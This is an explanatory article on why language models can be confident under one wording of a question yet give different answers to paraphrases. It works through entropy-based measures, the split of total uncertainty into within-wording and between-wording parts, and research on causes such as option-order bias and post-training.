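# Semantic consistency and confidence in language models: why a model can be certain yet sensitive to wording

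## Confidence in an answer and consistency across wordings

A large language model answers a question by continuing the text it is given. Its confidence is how strongly it favours one answer to a particular wording of the question. Its semantic consistency is the degree to which its answers keep the same meaning when the question is reworded to ask the same thing. High confidence in an answer to one wording is poor evidence that the model will give an equivalent answer to other wordings.

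Two wordings of a question are equivalent if a correct answer to one is also a correct answer to the other. "Wording" here covers everything about how a user presents the question, including its layout and the order of any answer options. For example, "Did Seinfeld premiere on NBC?" and "Did Seinfeld originally air on NBC?" are equivalent, and the correct answer to both is yes, because the sitcom *Seinfeld* began on that American network. Suppose a model answers "yes" to the first wording 95% of the time and "no" to the second 95% of the time. Someone who only uses one of the wordings will get the same answer almost every time, but two people who use different wordings will come away with opposite beliefs about the programme.

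### Where the 95% comes from

Language models work on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. As Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, lay out the process, the model computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, usually tens or hundreds of thousands of them, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature setting. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Under sampling, it picks at random in proportion to the probabilities. Under greedy decoding, it always takes the most probable token.

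A model's output distribution for one wording is the set of probabilities that it will give each possible answer. If the *Seinfeld* model replies in a single token, its output distribution for the first wording is 95% "yes" and 5% "no". The probability of a longer answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. There are too many possible longer answers to list, so a tester estimates the distribution by asking many times and counting the answers.

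Temperature changes the probabilities of a model's outputs without changing the model. In Hydari and Iqbal's example with four candidate tokens, the leading token has a probability of 0.637 at temperature 1, 0.869 at temperature 0.5 and 0.453 at temperature 2. The same arithmetic turns the 95% probability of "yes" at temperature 1 into 99.7% at temperature 0.5 and 81% at temperature 2. A report that a model gave one answer 99% of the time is therefore hard to interpret without the temperature.

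With greedy decoding, the model in the *Seinfeld* case answers "yes" to the first wording and "no" to the second on every run, and the 5% of exceptions disappear. Because greedy decoding removes this variation between runs, some researchers use it to isolate the effect of wording. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used it with 13 models on four benchmarks of factual and mathematical questions and found conflicting answers in up to 47% of their sets of paraphrases.

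Repeated greedy runs should match exactly, but in practice they sometimes don't. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models under 12 combinations of hardware and batch size (the number of prompts a machine processes together). In a common 16-bit number format, one reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems varied with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. The variation vanished in 32-bit arithmetic. Rounding causes the variation, because different machines add the same numbers in a different order and get very slightly different sums. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a small example of the same effect. One prompt, run in a batch of eight copies, produced text that first differed from the run-alone version at the 58th token, while three larger batches matched the run-alone version.

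Rounding can change a greedy choice only when the two leading tokens are nearly tied, so it won't change a one-word answer with a 95-to-5 split. But a model that writes pages of reasoning before answering will encounter many near-ties, so a tester who sees an answer change between wordings should rerun each wording before attributing the change to the wording.

### Entropy over meanings

Entropy condenses an output distribution into one number for uncertainty:

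H = −Σ p log₂ p

The sum runs over the possible answers, and the base-2 logarithm gives the result in bits. With two answers, entropy is highest at a 50/50 split, where it is 1 bit. It falls to 0.72 bits at 80/20, 0.29 bits at 95/5, and 0 when one answer is certain.

Entropy does not depend on which answer is likely. Both wordings of the *Seinfeld* question have an entropy of 0.29 bits, even though their likely answers are opposite.

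There is a difficulty with applying the formula to free text. A model can put the same answer in many ways, and if each string of words counts as a separate answer, the entropy will mostly measure variety of phrasing. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced semantic entropy to deal with this. They add up the probabilities of all answers that share a meaning and take the entropy of the totals. In their illustration, a model asked for the capital of France says "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Over the three strings the entropy is 1.36 bits. Over the two meanings, at 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.47. (Kuhn and colleagues print 0.94 and 0.33 because they use natural logarithms.)

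The study used a smaller language model to decide which answers share a meaning. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question, which is needed because "Paris" alone implies nothing. In a hand check of 300 answers, the model's judgements were right 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another. That is good enough for most purposes, but every wrong grouping introduces error into the entropy.

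Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies for one wording of a question. Like the plain entropy it replaces, it doesn't measure how the answers change when the question is reworded.

### Consistency across wordings

The *Seinfeld* verbs come from *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021), which gave later researchers their basic definition of consistency. The researchers tested an earlier kind of model, such as BERT, that fills in a blank in a sentence. Their collection of paraphrases, ParaRel, has 328 sentence patterns for 38 kinds of fact, such as where a person was born or which network first showed a series. A model was consistent on a pair of patterns if it filled both blanks with the same name, and its score was the share of pairs on which it did so. The best model scored 61.1%, even though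 the researchers had made the task easier by restricting answers to a list of plausible names. Scores varied widely by kind of fact. The large version of BERT scored 92% on capital cities and 44% on who owns what.

Matching names works for one-word answers but not for sentences. *Measuring Reliability of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency* (Raj, Rosati and Majumdar, 2022) proposed comparing meanings instead. *Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models* (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) developed the idea further and checked several ways of scoring agreement against the judgments of three volunteers on answers to 100 questions. Entropy over groups of answers with the same meaning tracked the volunteers' judgments best, with a correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.26 for counting shared words.

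Consistency scores from different studies often aren't comparable, because the studies calculate them differently. Elazar and colleagues measure the share of pairs of wordings that get the same answer. *Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026) measures the share of wordings that get the most common answer. If eight of ten wordings get "yes" and two get "no", the first method gives 64% and the second gives 80%. If there are only two wordings and they get opposite answers, the scores are 0% and 50%.

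### What consistency is not

"Consistency" sometimes also means agreement among repeated samples of one wording. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this sample consistency and treats it as a sign of confidence, but notes that a model can score high on it and be confidently wrong. In the *Seinfeld* case, two answers agree 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²) when they come from the same wording and 9.5% of the time (2 × 0.95 × 0.05) when they come from different wordings.

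Raj and colleagues measured something close to both quantities on real models. For OpenAI's text-davinci-003, agreement between answers was 82.1 out of 100 when they repeated a question at different temperatures and 53.9 when they paraphrased it. All eight models they tested agreed less across paraphrases. The comparison is rough because the paraphrased runs also used sampling, so some of their disagreement would have occurred without rewording. On open-ended requests, the gap can be small. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared replies from 42 models and found an average similarity of 0.821 within one prompt and 0.781 across paraphrases. However, those requests had no single right answer, and two replies on one topic can be very similar yet differ on the point a yes/no question would ask about.

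Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy. Elazar and colleagues included a dummy system that always named the most common answer for each kind of fact. It was 100% consistent and answered 23.1% of questions correctly. Only high accuracy guarantees high consistency. A model that answers 95% of questions correctly under each of two wordings must give the same answer to at least 90% of them, but at 50% accuracy its answers could differ on every question. Evidence on how the two are related in practice is mixed. Elazar and colleagues found correlations of 0.67 to 0.82 between accuracy and consistency, while Raj and colleagues found no clear relation. This may be partly because Raj and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people commonly get wrong, and a model can repeat a popular mistake under every wording.

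Calibration is the match between a confidence score and the observed frequency of correct answers. If a model is calibrated, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) point out in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that a system that is right 60% of the time overall and reports 60% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for telling good answers from bad. They also stress that calibration depends on the set of questions. It depends on the wordings as well. A model might answer 100 questions at 95% confidence and get 95 right, then get only 5 right at the same confidence after a rewording that flips every answer. A test with only the first set of wordings would show excellent calibration and accuracy.

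Matta and colleagues make stability under paraphrase a separate requirement. By their definition, a model should have the same confidence in a given answer for equivalent prompts. The *Seinfeld* model fails this requirement because its confidence in "yes" is 95% under one wording and 5% under the other. But they computed a looser measure, which takes the model's confidence in whichever answer is most likely under each wording and compares the two levels. The difference is zero for the *Seinfeld* model, so the measure misses the change in answer.

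They also warn against reading a sampling frequency as a belief. Answering "yes" in 95% of samples describes the model's output at a particular temperature. Treating that 95% as the model's own estimate of the probability that "yes" is true requires a further assumption, which they call sampling faithfulness.

Four hypothetical models show how much these properties can diverge. Each model answers 100 yes/no questions, each asked in two equivalent wordings. The correct answer is "yes" for half of the questions. A model's accuracy is the share of questions for which its more frequent answer is correct, with ties broken at random.

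| Behaviour | Two samples of one wording agree | Same output distribution under both wordings | Confidence / share correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 100% | Yes | 100% / 50% | 50% |
| 95% "yes" to the first wording, 95% "no" to the second | 90.5% | No | 95% / 50% | 50% |
| 50% "yes" to both | 50% | Yes | 50% / 50% | 50% |
| Right answer 60% of the time to both | 52% | Yes | 60% / 100% | 100% |

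Two answers from the coin-flipping model in the third row differ half the time, so the model would score as inconsistent if we counted matching answers, even though rewording has no effect on it. Comparing whole output distributions avoids this problem because it separates the effect of wording from sampling noise.

The same problem affects entropy. Kuhn and colleagues apply the formula to many answers to one wording and call the result uncertainty, while Raj and colleagues apply it to answers gathered across wordings and use it to measure consistency. Mixing the *Seinfeld* model's answers to its two wordings in equal parts gives an entropy of 1 bit, the same as the coin-flipper's. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 28 language models, distinguishes these two cases by computing the average entropy under each wording and a separate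 score for how much the output distributions differ between wordings.

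## Splitting total uncertainty into two parts

The entropy of a model's pooled answers to all the wordings of a question equals the entropy for each wording, averaged across wordings, plus a measure of how much the answers differ between wordings.

### The proof

Suppose a tester has n equivalent wordings of a question. Write p_w(a) for the probability that the model gives answer a to wording w, counting answers with the same meaning as one. The pooled distribution is the average of the output distributions:

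p̄(a) = (1/n) Σ_w p_w(a)

It describes the answers someone would get by picking a wording at random each time. For the *Seinfeld* model, it is 50% "yes" and 50% "no", even though neither wording gives an even split.

Pooled entropy is the entropy of this distribution, H(p̄). Within-wording uncertainty is the average of the separate entropies, (1/n) Σ_w H(p_w). To measure disagreement, we need a distance between each output distribution and the pool, and the usual choice is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

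D(p_w ‖ p̄) = Σ_a p_w(a) log₂ [p_w(a) / p̄(a)]

The Kullback-Leibler divergence of one wording's answer distribution from the average distribution across wordings is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. Its average over the wordings is the between-wording disagreement, which equals the generalized Jensen-Shannon divergence.

The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so the divergence for one wording splits in two:

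D(p_w ‖ p̄) = −H(p_w) − Σ_a p_w(a) log₂ p̄(a)

Now average both sides over the wordings. The −H(p_w) terms average to minus the within-wording uncertainty. In the remaining sum, log₂ p̄(a) is the same for every wording, so the averaging only turns p_w(a) into p̄(a). That leaves −Σ_a p̄(a) log₂ p̄(a), which is the pooled entropy. Between-wording disagreement therefore equals pooled entropy minus within-wording uncertainty, or

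pooled entropy = within-wording uncertainty + between-wording disagreement

The divergence is never negative, so the entropy of the pooled distribution is at least the average entropy under the separate wordings. The two are equal only if the model has the same output distribution under every wording.

The argument also applies outside language models and to measures other than this kind of entropy. Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*, prove a version for any concave measure of uncertainty, meaning any measure for which the uncertainty of an averaged distribution is at least the average uncertainty of the individual distributions. Variance is one such measure, and some researchers split it in the same way.

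Between-wording disagreement is also the mutual information between the wording and the answer, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Someone guessing the *Seinfeld* model's next answer without seeing the question has 1 bit of uncertainty. Seeing which wording the user chose reduces this to 0.29 bits, and the difference of 0.71 bits is the between-wording disagreement.

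### Getting the sum to balance

In their survey of moral beliefs, Scherrer and colleagues call pooled entropy "marginal action entropy" and within-wording uncertainty "average question-form-specific action entropy", or QF-E. Their "question-form consistency", or QF-C, is one minus the between-wording disagreement. In their terms, the result above is

marginal action entropy = QF-E + (1 − QF-C)

They use QF-E and QF-C to diagnose whether a model's high marginal action entropy comes from inconsistent answers, a question that is ambiguous to the model, or both. Numerically, these are the only possibilities, because the equation divides all the pooled entropy between the two scores.

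The two parts add up to the total only if all three quantities use the same weights for the wordings. Scherrer and colleagues point out that there is no obvious natural distribution over the ways people might ask a question, so the analyst has to choose one. They gave their six question forms equal weight. *Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) likewise assumes that all paraphrases of a question are equally likely.

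This choice affects the scores. If 90% of users asked whether *Seinfeld* premiered on NBC and 10% asked whether it originally aired there, 86% of the pooled answers would be "yes". Pooled entropy would fall from 1 bit to 0.58 and disagreement from 0.71 to 0.30, with no change in the model. A disagreement score therefore depends on the wordings and their weights as well as the model.

Two other mistakes can keep the parts from adding up to the total. The first is grouping answers by meaning separately for each wording. This can put the same answer in different categories, so the tester needs a single list of meanings for the whole pool. The second is using the entropy of the answers to the original wording as the total. For the *Seinfeld* model, that entropy is 0.29 bits, so subtracting the within-wording uncertainty of 0.29 bits would give a disagreement of zero.

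### Three cases with two answers

| Output distributions ("yes"/"no") | Pooled distribution | Pooled entropy | Within-wording uncertainty | Between-wording disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95/5 under every wording | 95/5 | 0.29 bits | 0.29 bits | 0 bits |
| 95/5 under half the wordings, 5/95 under the rest | 50/50 | 1 bit | 0.29 bits | 0.71 bits |
| 50/50 under every wording | 50/50 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

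Under a 95/5 wording, the divergence from a 50/50 pool is 0.95 × log₂(0.95/0.5) + 0.05 × log₂(0.05/0.5), which is 0.88 − 0.17 = 0.71 bits. A 5/95 wording gives the same figure by symmetry.

The last two rows have the same pool and the first two have the same within-wording uncertainty, so we need both numbers to identify the model that reverses its answer. That model is certain yet sensitive because it has low within-wording uncertainty and high between-wording disagreement.

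Disagreement isn't proportional to the number of wordings that get a different answer. If nine wordings always get "yes" and a tenth always gets "no", disagreement is already 0.47 bits, nearly half its value for an even split. Disagreement can also be positive when the most likely answer is the same for every wording. If a model says "yes" 95% of the time to one wording and 55% of the time to another, disagreement is 0.17 bits.

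*Confidence Without Cause* (2026), a study of language models' sensitivity to wording in physics problems, argues against relying on the answer-flip rate, the share of pairs of wordings that get different answers, partly because it ignores changes in confidence that leave the top answer in place. The study also describes a Jensen-Shannon measure that compares wordings two at a time and averages over the pairs. With two wordings, this average equals the generalized measure. With four wordings, two always getting "yes" and two always getting "no", the generalized measure is 1 bit, but the pairwise average is 0.67 bits because only four of the six pairs disagree. The pairwise average therefore can't replace the generalized measure in the sum for total uncertainty.

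QF-C also depends on the unit used. *Confidence Without Cause* uses nats, the unit for natural logarithms, in which the Jensen-Shannon divergence between two distributions can't exceed 0.69. A two-answer question with the greatest possible disagreement has a QF-C of 0 in bits and 0.31 in nats, so the same behaviour looks more consistent in nats.

### The 1-bit ceiling

With two possible answers, no distribution has an entropy above 1 bit. This applies to the pool as well, so

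within-wording uncertainty + between-wording disagreement ≤ 1 bit

For a yes/no question, disagreement and within-wording uncertainty add up to at most 1 bit, so if disagreement is 0.71 bits, within-wording uncertainty is at most 0.29. On a chart with one measure on each axis, every such question therefore falls inside the triangle with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), whatever the model. The limit exists because a model's answers can differ strongly between wordings only if it leans strongly toward yes or no under each one.

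Because the two measures can't add up to more than 1 bit, the ceiling alone can produce low within-wording uncertainty on the questions with the most disagreement, and a negative correlation between the measures. Neither finding is therefore a discovery about a model. Among questions whose pooled answers are evenly split, the measures always add up to exactly 1 bit, so any variation in them is perfectly negatively correlated. The ceiling also affects any scheme that sorts models into four quadrants. In the moral survey, the cut-offs for uncertainty and inconsistency were 0.7 and 0.4, which add up to more than 1, so no model could have been in the quadrant for high uncertainty and high inconsistency.

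When within-wording uncertainty is low, the ceiling allows a wide range of disagreement. At 0.29 bits, for example, disagreement can be anywhere from 0 to 0.71 bits, and the first two cases in the table are the two extremes. A model's confidence therefore doesn't determine whether its answers change when the question is reworded, but a test can show whether they do.

With K possible answers, total uncertainty can reach log₂ K bits, or 2 bits for a four-option question. A model can then be both uncertain and sensitive to wording. Suppose it splits its probability evenly between options A and B under one wording and between C and D under another. Averaged over the two wordings, its probability is spread evenly across all four options. The total is 2 bits, with 1 bit from uncertainty within each wording and 1 bit from disagreement between them.

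With n wordings, disagreement also can't exceed log₂ n bits, because identifying which wording was used takes at most that much information. For two wordings the limit is 1 bit, however many answers are possible. If there are only two possible answers, an odd number of wordings can't split evenly between them, so disagreement among three wordings can't exceed 0.92 bits.

These limits make raw scores hard to compare between questions with different numbers of options. If a model gives a different answer, with certainty, to each of four wordings of a four-option question, disagreement is 2 bits and QF-C, which is one minus disagreement, is −1. Dividing both parts by log₂ K keeps their sum to at most 1. Free text has no fixed K, so it is better to report the bits unchanged there.

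### The between-wording share

The between-wording share is disagreement divided by pooled entropy. Statisticians call this kind of ratio the uncertainty coefficient. The share is 0% for both the model that says "yes" 95% of the time under every wording and the coin-flipper, and 71% for the model that reverses its answer.

The share distinguishes between cases that have the same disagreement for different reasons. The model that says "yes" 95% of the time to one wording and 55% to another has a disagreement of 0.17 bits and a pooled entropy of 0.81 bits, so its share is 21%. Most of the variation in its answers would remain if everyone used the same wording. A model that always says "yes" to 39 wordings and "no" to a fortieth also has a disagreement of 0.17 bits, but its share is 100% because wording explains all the variation in its answers.

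That 100% also shows how the share can mislead, because 39 of the model's 40 wordings agree completely, yet a reader might conclude that the model is extremely sensitive. The smaller the pooled entropy, the less a reader can learn from the share about how much the answers vary. If nine wordings always get "yes" and a tenth gets it 90% of the time, only 1% of the pooled answers are "no", but the share is 42%. If the tester drew ten answers per wording, a single stray "no" would produce this figure.

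When the pooled entropy is zero, the share of uncertainty due to wording is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Cox and colleagues use a similar ratio, with variance in place of entropy, and avoid this by adding a small constant to the numerator and twice that constant to the denominator. A model that gives the same answer every time, whatever the wording, therefore scores 0.5, as if wording accounted for half of its uncertainty. Leaving the entry blank would be clearer.

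Cox and colleagues also warn that their ratio is above zero even for a model that ignores wording, because the averages of small samples differ by chance. They put this baseline at one divided by the number of samples per paraphrase. With two samples for each of six paraphrases, the ratio for the chat version of Meta's Llama 2 model on a set of trivia questions was 53.5%, only 3.5 points above the baseline of 50%. With six samples for each of two paraphrases, it was 38.0%, which is 21.3 points above the baseline of 16.7%.

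The share also depends on temperature. The *Seinfeld* model's share is 71% at temperature 1, but it would be 97% at temperature 0.5 and 31% at temperature 2, because a higher temperature adds variation under each wording and makes the wordings' answer distributions more alike. Under greedy decoding, if repeated runs match, within-wording uncertainty is zero, so the share is 100% if the answer changes with the wording and undefined if it doesn't. A share is easiest to interpret when reported with the pooled entropy and the temperature. Readers can also use the share and the pooled entropy to calculate both parts in bits.

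### Epistemic or aleatoric?

Other researchers name the two parts after the standard distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, but they disagree about which part is which. Aleatoric uncertainty is due to chance in whatever the model is predicting, and more information can't reduce it. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a fair coin, where no amount of training data would allow a better forecast than 50% heads. Epistemic uncertainty is due to a lack of knowledge, and more information can reduce it.

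Researchers used the entropy formula to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty before anyone applied it to wordings. In that earlier version, they train several models on the same data and ask them all the same question. The average entropy of the individual models counts as aleatoric uncertainty, and the disagreement between the models counts as epistemic. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023) explain in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* that models that have learned the true distribution will all agree, so any remaining entropy comes from the question. Models that have failed to learn it tend to disagree because they fail in different ways.

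Training several large language models for this purpose is usually too expensive, and *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) notes that there is no practical way to estimate the disagreement term at that scale. But *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that treating a single model as the whole range of possible models sets the epistemic term to zero, so even plain ignorance counts as aleatoric. Some researchers therefore keep one model and vary its input instead.

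Cox and colleagues vary the input by paraphrasing, for example by turning "Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?" into "Who succeeded Arthur Balfour as Prime Minister of Britain?" They call disagreement between the answers to different paraphrases epistemic uncertainty, and the uncertainty under each paraphrase, averaged across paraphrases, aleatoric uncertainty. They argue that a model whose answers change with the paraphrase has fitted too closely to particular strings of words, because the answer should depend only on what the question means.

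Hou and colleagues vary the input by clarifying it. Their example is "Who is the president of this country?", which nobody can answer without knowing the country. A language model writes several possible clarifications, such as "This country refers to the US", and the tested model answers the question with each one attached. The formula is the same, but Hou and colleagues call the disagreement between these answers aleatoric, because it comes from an ambiguity in the question that more training would not remove. The uncertainty that remains under each clarification is their estimate of the epistemic part. Walha and colleagues also use clarifications and label the two parts the same way.

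| What varies | Disagreement in an ideal model | Name for the disagreement | Name for the average uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, with the question fixed | None | Epistemic | Aleatoric |
| Paraphrases of one question (Cox and colleagues) | None | Epistemic | Aleatoric |
| Clarifications of an ambiguous question (Hou and colleagues) | As much as the true answers differ | Aleatoric | Epistemic |

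All disagreement between a model's answers to paraphrases is a fault in the model, because paraphrases are equivalent. Clarifications aren't equivalent, so their correct answers can differ. A model that named the same president for the United States and France would be wrong about at least one of them. The formula can give the same values in both cases. A perfect model asked about the two countries gives two different answers with certainty, so it has 0 bits of within-wording uncertainty and 1 bit of disagreement. A model that gives opposite answers to two paraphrases with certainty has the same values.

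Hou and colleagues have evidence that when a model's answers differ across clarifications of a question, the question is more likely to be ambiguous. They tested this with GPT-3.5 on 200 questions from a dataset with human labels for ambiguity. Disagreement between the answers ranked a random ambiguous question above a random clear one 72% of the time, compared with 55% for semantic entropy on the original question. The figure was 90% when they used the dataset's own clarifications instead of machine-written ones.

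But the clear questions still had an average disagreement of 0.28, against 0.67 for the ambiguous ones. By Hou and colleagues' reasoning, a clear question needs no clarification, so its disagreement should be near zero. Some of the 0.28 may be sampling noise, or the result of needless clarifications that changed the question. Some may also be sensitivity to the added words, which Cox and colleagues would treat as epistemic uncertainty but Hou and colleagues would label as ambiguity.

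In another experiment in the same paper, Hou and colleagues tried to detect wrong answers by having a language model rephrase the questions instead of clarifying them. They used only the total uncertainty, so they didn't need to label its parts. If they had split it and kept their labels, they would have called disagreement between rephrasings aleatoric, whereas Cox and colleagues call it epistemic.

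The labels for the average uncertainty can also mislead. If a model guesses evenly under every paraphrase because it lacks a fact, Cox and colleagues' scheme still classifies its uncertainty as aleatoric. Hou and colleagues' scheme classifies uncertainty about a fair coin toss as epistemic when the model gives even odds under every clarification, even though there is nothing more to know. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that their use of "epistemic" departs from the traditional definition and assumes that ambiguity is the only source of aleatoric uncertainty.

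Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, also object to the word "aleatoric". They point out that aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible by definition, yet Hou and colleagues propose to reduce it by asking the user what they meant. The two groups have different remedies in mind. A model can't learn from more training which country a user is thinking of, but it can find out by asking. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues conclude that the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty only makes sense relative to a chosen model of the situation, and they call any uncertainty epistemic if an available experiment would reduce it. By that definition, the disagreement is epistemic in both set-ups.

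This is consistent, but it can blur uncertainty about what the model will say with uncertainty about what is true. Learning which wording a user chose reduces an observer's uncertainty about the *Seinfeld* model's answer, but it doesn't help settle whether *Seinfeld* premiered on NBC. A developer could remove all the between-wording disagreement by forcing every user to use the same wording, but this would add no information about television to the model.

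The distinction between chance and ignorance is still meaningful. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* cites work in which small classifiers using a model's internal activations could separate questions that nobody can answer from questions that a larger model can. But the output distribution alone doesn't reveal this difference. The terms "within-wording" and "between-wording" describe only how a tester split the total uncertainty. To call disagreement between wordings a fault in the model, the tester also has to show that the wordings were equivalent.

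## Why a model can be certain under each wording and still disagree with itself

A language model calculates its probabilities from tokens, and two wordings of a question are different sequences of tokens. Nothing in the calculation guarantees that wordings with the same meaning will produce the same probabilities. A model can therefore overfit to particular strings of words, as Cox and colleagues argue, and respond to two paraphrases as if they were different questions.

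### A worked illustration

The log-odds of an answer with probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). They are zero when p is 50%, positive above that and negative below it. If "yes" and "no" are the only candidate tokens and the temperature is 1, the log-odds of "yes" are its score minus the score of "no".

Suppose these log-odds are the sum of a content term, which depends only on what the question means, and a wording term, which depends only on how the user phrases it. Say the content term is 0.5, and the wording term is +4 under wording A and −4 under wording B.

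| | Content term | Wording term | Log-odds of "yes" | Probability of "yes" | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording A | 0.5 | +4 | 4.5 | 0.99 | 0.09 bits |
| Wording B | 0.5 | −4 | −3.5 | 0.03 | 0.19 bits |
| Content alone | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.96 bits |

Within-wording uncertainty is 0.14 bits and between-wording disagreement is 0.86 bits, so this model is certain yet sensitive, although the content alone gives it only a slight lean towards "yes". Low entropy shows that the sum of the content and wording terms is far from zero, but not how much each term contributes. A model with a content term of 4.5 and no wording term would have the same output distribution under wording A, so sampling under wording A alone could not distinguish the two models, however many samples were taken.

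Testing wording B as well lets us calculate the difference between the two wording terms, which is 8. To find the content term, we also have to assume that the wording terms cancel out over the wordings tested. They do here, so the average of the log-odds equals the content term, 0.5. The pooled distribution, which averages the probabilities instead, gives 0.51 rather than the 0.62 that content alone would give.

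Real networks don't keep content and wording in separate terms. But the sum shows that a model can be certain yet sensitive to wording only if the wording effect is strong enough to outweigh the content and the totals are far from zero. Dividing every number in the illustration by ten gives a 61% probability of "yes" under wording A and 41% under wording B. The more likely answer still changes with the wording, but the disagreement is only 0.03 bits. Some proposed causes would create a wording effect, and others would only magnify an existing one.

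### What could create a wording effect

The best-documented wording effect is in multiple-choice questions, where models favour options because of their position in the list or their letter. Testers can show this causal effect by reordering the options and changing nothing else. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reviews earlier findings, including accuracy losses of 13% to 75% after reordering. It concludes that the size of the bias is well established but its direction is disputed. One experiment it reviews moved the letters independently of the positions and found that letters mattered more. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) found that position mattered more than the letter on legal questions.

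Even a weak preference for a letter or position can change an answer if the content leaves the model nearly undecided. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Park and Lee, 2026) splits a common measure of option bias into the share of questions whose answer changes when the options are reordered and how unevenly the model chooses letters on those questions. Across 41 model versions and 12 benchmarks, the share of changed answers tracked how uncertain the models were, while the unevenness tracked their prior preference for particular letters. Much of the order effect may therefore come from questions on which the model was already unsure, so the effect isn't good evidence that confident answers change when the options are reordered.

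*Many Solutions, One Answer* (Hou and Tang, 2026) gives better evidence that order can determine an answer a model gives reliably. It tested models on logic puzzles with several correct solutions. When a puzzle had two solutions, the models' most frequent solution made up 78% to 88% of their valid answers, compared with the 57% expected by chance in 32 random picks. Which solution was most frequent depended on the order in which the puzzle listed the possible values. In the three main models, reversing that order raised the share of the solution favoured by the new order by 38 to 42 percentage points.

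Hou and Tang explain this by proposing that the models behave as if they fill in the most constrained item first, try its values in the order given, and stop at the first complete solution. On new puzzles where this rule and a simpler one predicted different solutions, this rule matched 42% to 48% of answers and the simpler one matched 11% to 16%. The models could also produce the solutions they rarely chose, since they found the solution at least 95% of the time on average when extra clues left only one possible. Both solutions to these puzzles were correct, so switching between them was not an error, but the result shows that a model can repeatedly give one answer because of how a prompt presents the options.

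Another possible cause is familiarity with a template, meaning a layout or phrasing that the model saw often in training. Kang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *When Format Changes Meaning*, fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on questions in eight layouts, then asked it questions from its training set in 32 unfamiliar layouts. Its accuracy rose from 76% to 92%, as expected for questions it had already seen. But the share of questions whose answers varied between layouts also rose, from 18% to 21%. A three-point rise on one dataset is weak evidence that fine-tuning creates sensitivity to wording, but it shows that training on varied layouts may not remove it.

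*RoParQ* (2025) reports more success. Fine-tuning with paraphrases and written reasoning made small models about as consistent as much larger ones. However, the paper measured consistency by the standard deviation of accuracy across phrasings, which can be zero even if the model reverses every answer.

In *Causal Understanding by LLMs*, Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci (2025) tested seven models, six of which were known to have trained on the Pile, a public collection that includes abstracts of medical papers. They asked the models to classify causal claims in sentences from those abstracts and in paraphrases of them. The Pythia models among the six were more uncertain about the paraphrases but no less accurate, which fits the idea that familiar wording adds confidence without adding knowledge. But the Pythia models were close to guessing throughout, so it remains a conjecture that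 familiarity produces opposite answers with high confidence.

Another conjecture is that recall depends on phrasing. Faghih and colleagues suggest that equivalent questions may activate different patterns in the network, so that one wording retrieves a stored fact and another does not. They did not test this, but Kang and colleagues found that adding a supporting fact to each question in a science dataset reduced Llama's inconsistency from 9% to 7% and GPT-4o's from 5% to 3%. This fits the conjecture, because a model that is given the fact has less need to recall it. But each drop amounts to only about 15 questions out of 741, and the added fact also made the questions easier, raising Llama's accuracy from 82% to 91%.

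### What could magnify it

After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. This stage, called post-training, usually concentrates probability on fewer outputs. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) measures this with a branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens. Post-training cut it by a factor of two to five overall, and at the start of some answers it fell from about 12 to 1.2.

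A model can become more certain without becoming more accurate. Dolly 12B is Pythia 12B after instruction tuning. In Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues' test, where a random guess among four options has an entropy of 2 bits, Pythia's average entropy was 1.90 bits and Dolly's was 0.76, but Dolly was right 21.2% of the time and Pythia 23.1%. If post-training amplifies a model's existing preferences, it can turn a weak wording effect into a strong one. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) offers some support for this. When models were asked to make random choices, a model's preferences before post-training predicted which output post-trained models settled on, even across model families.

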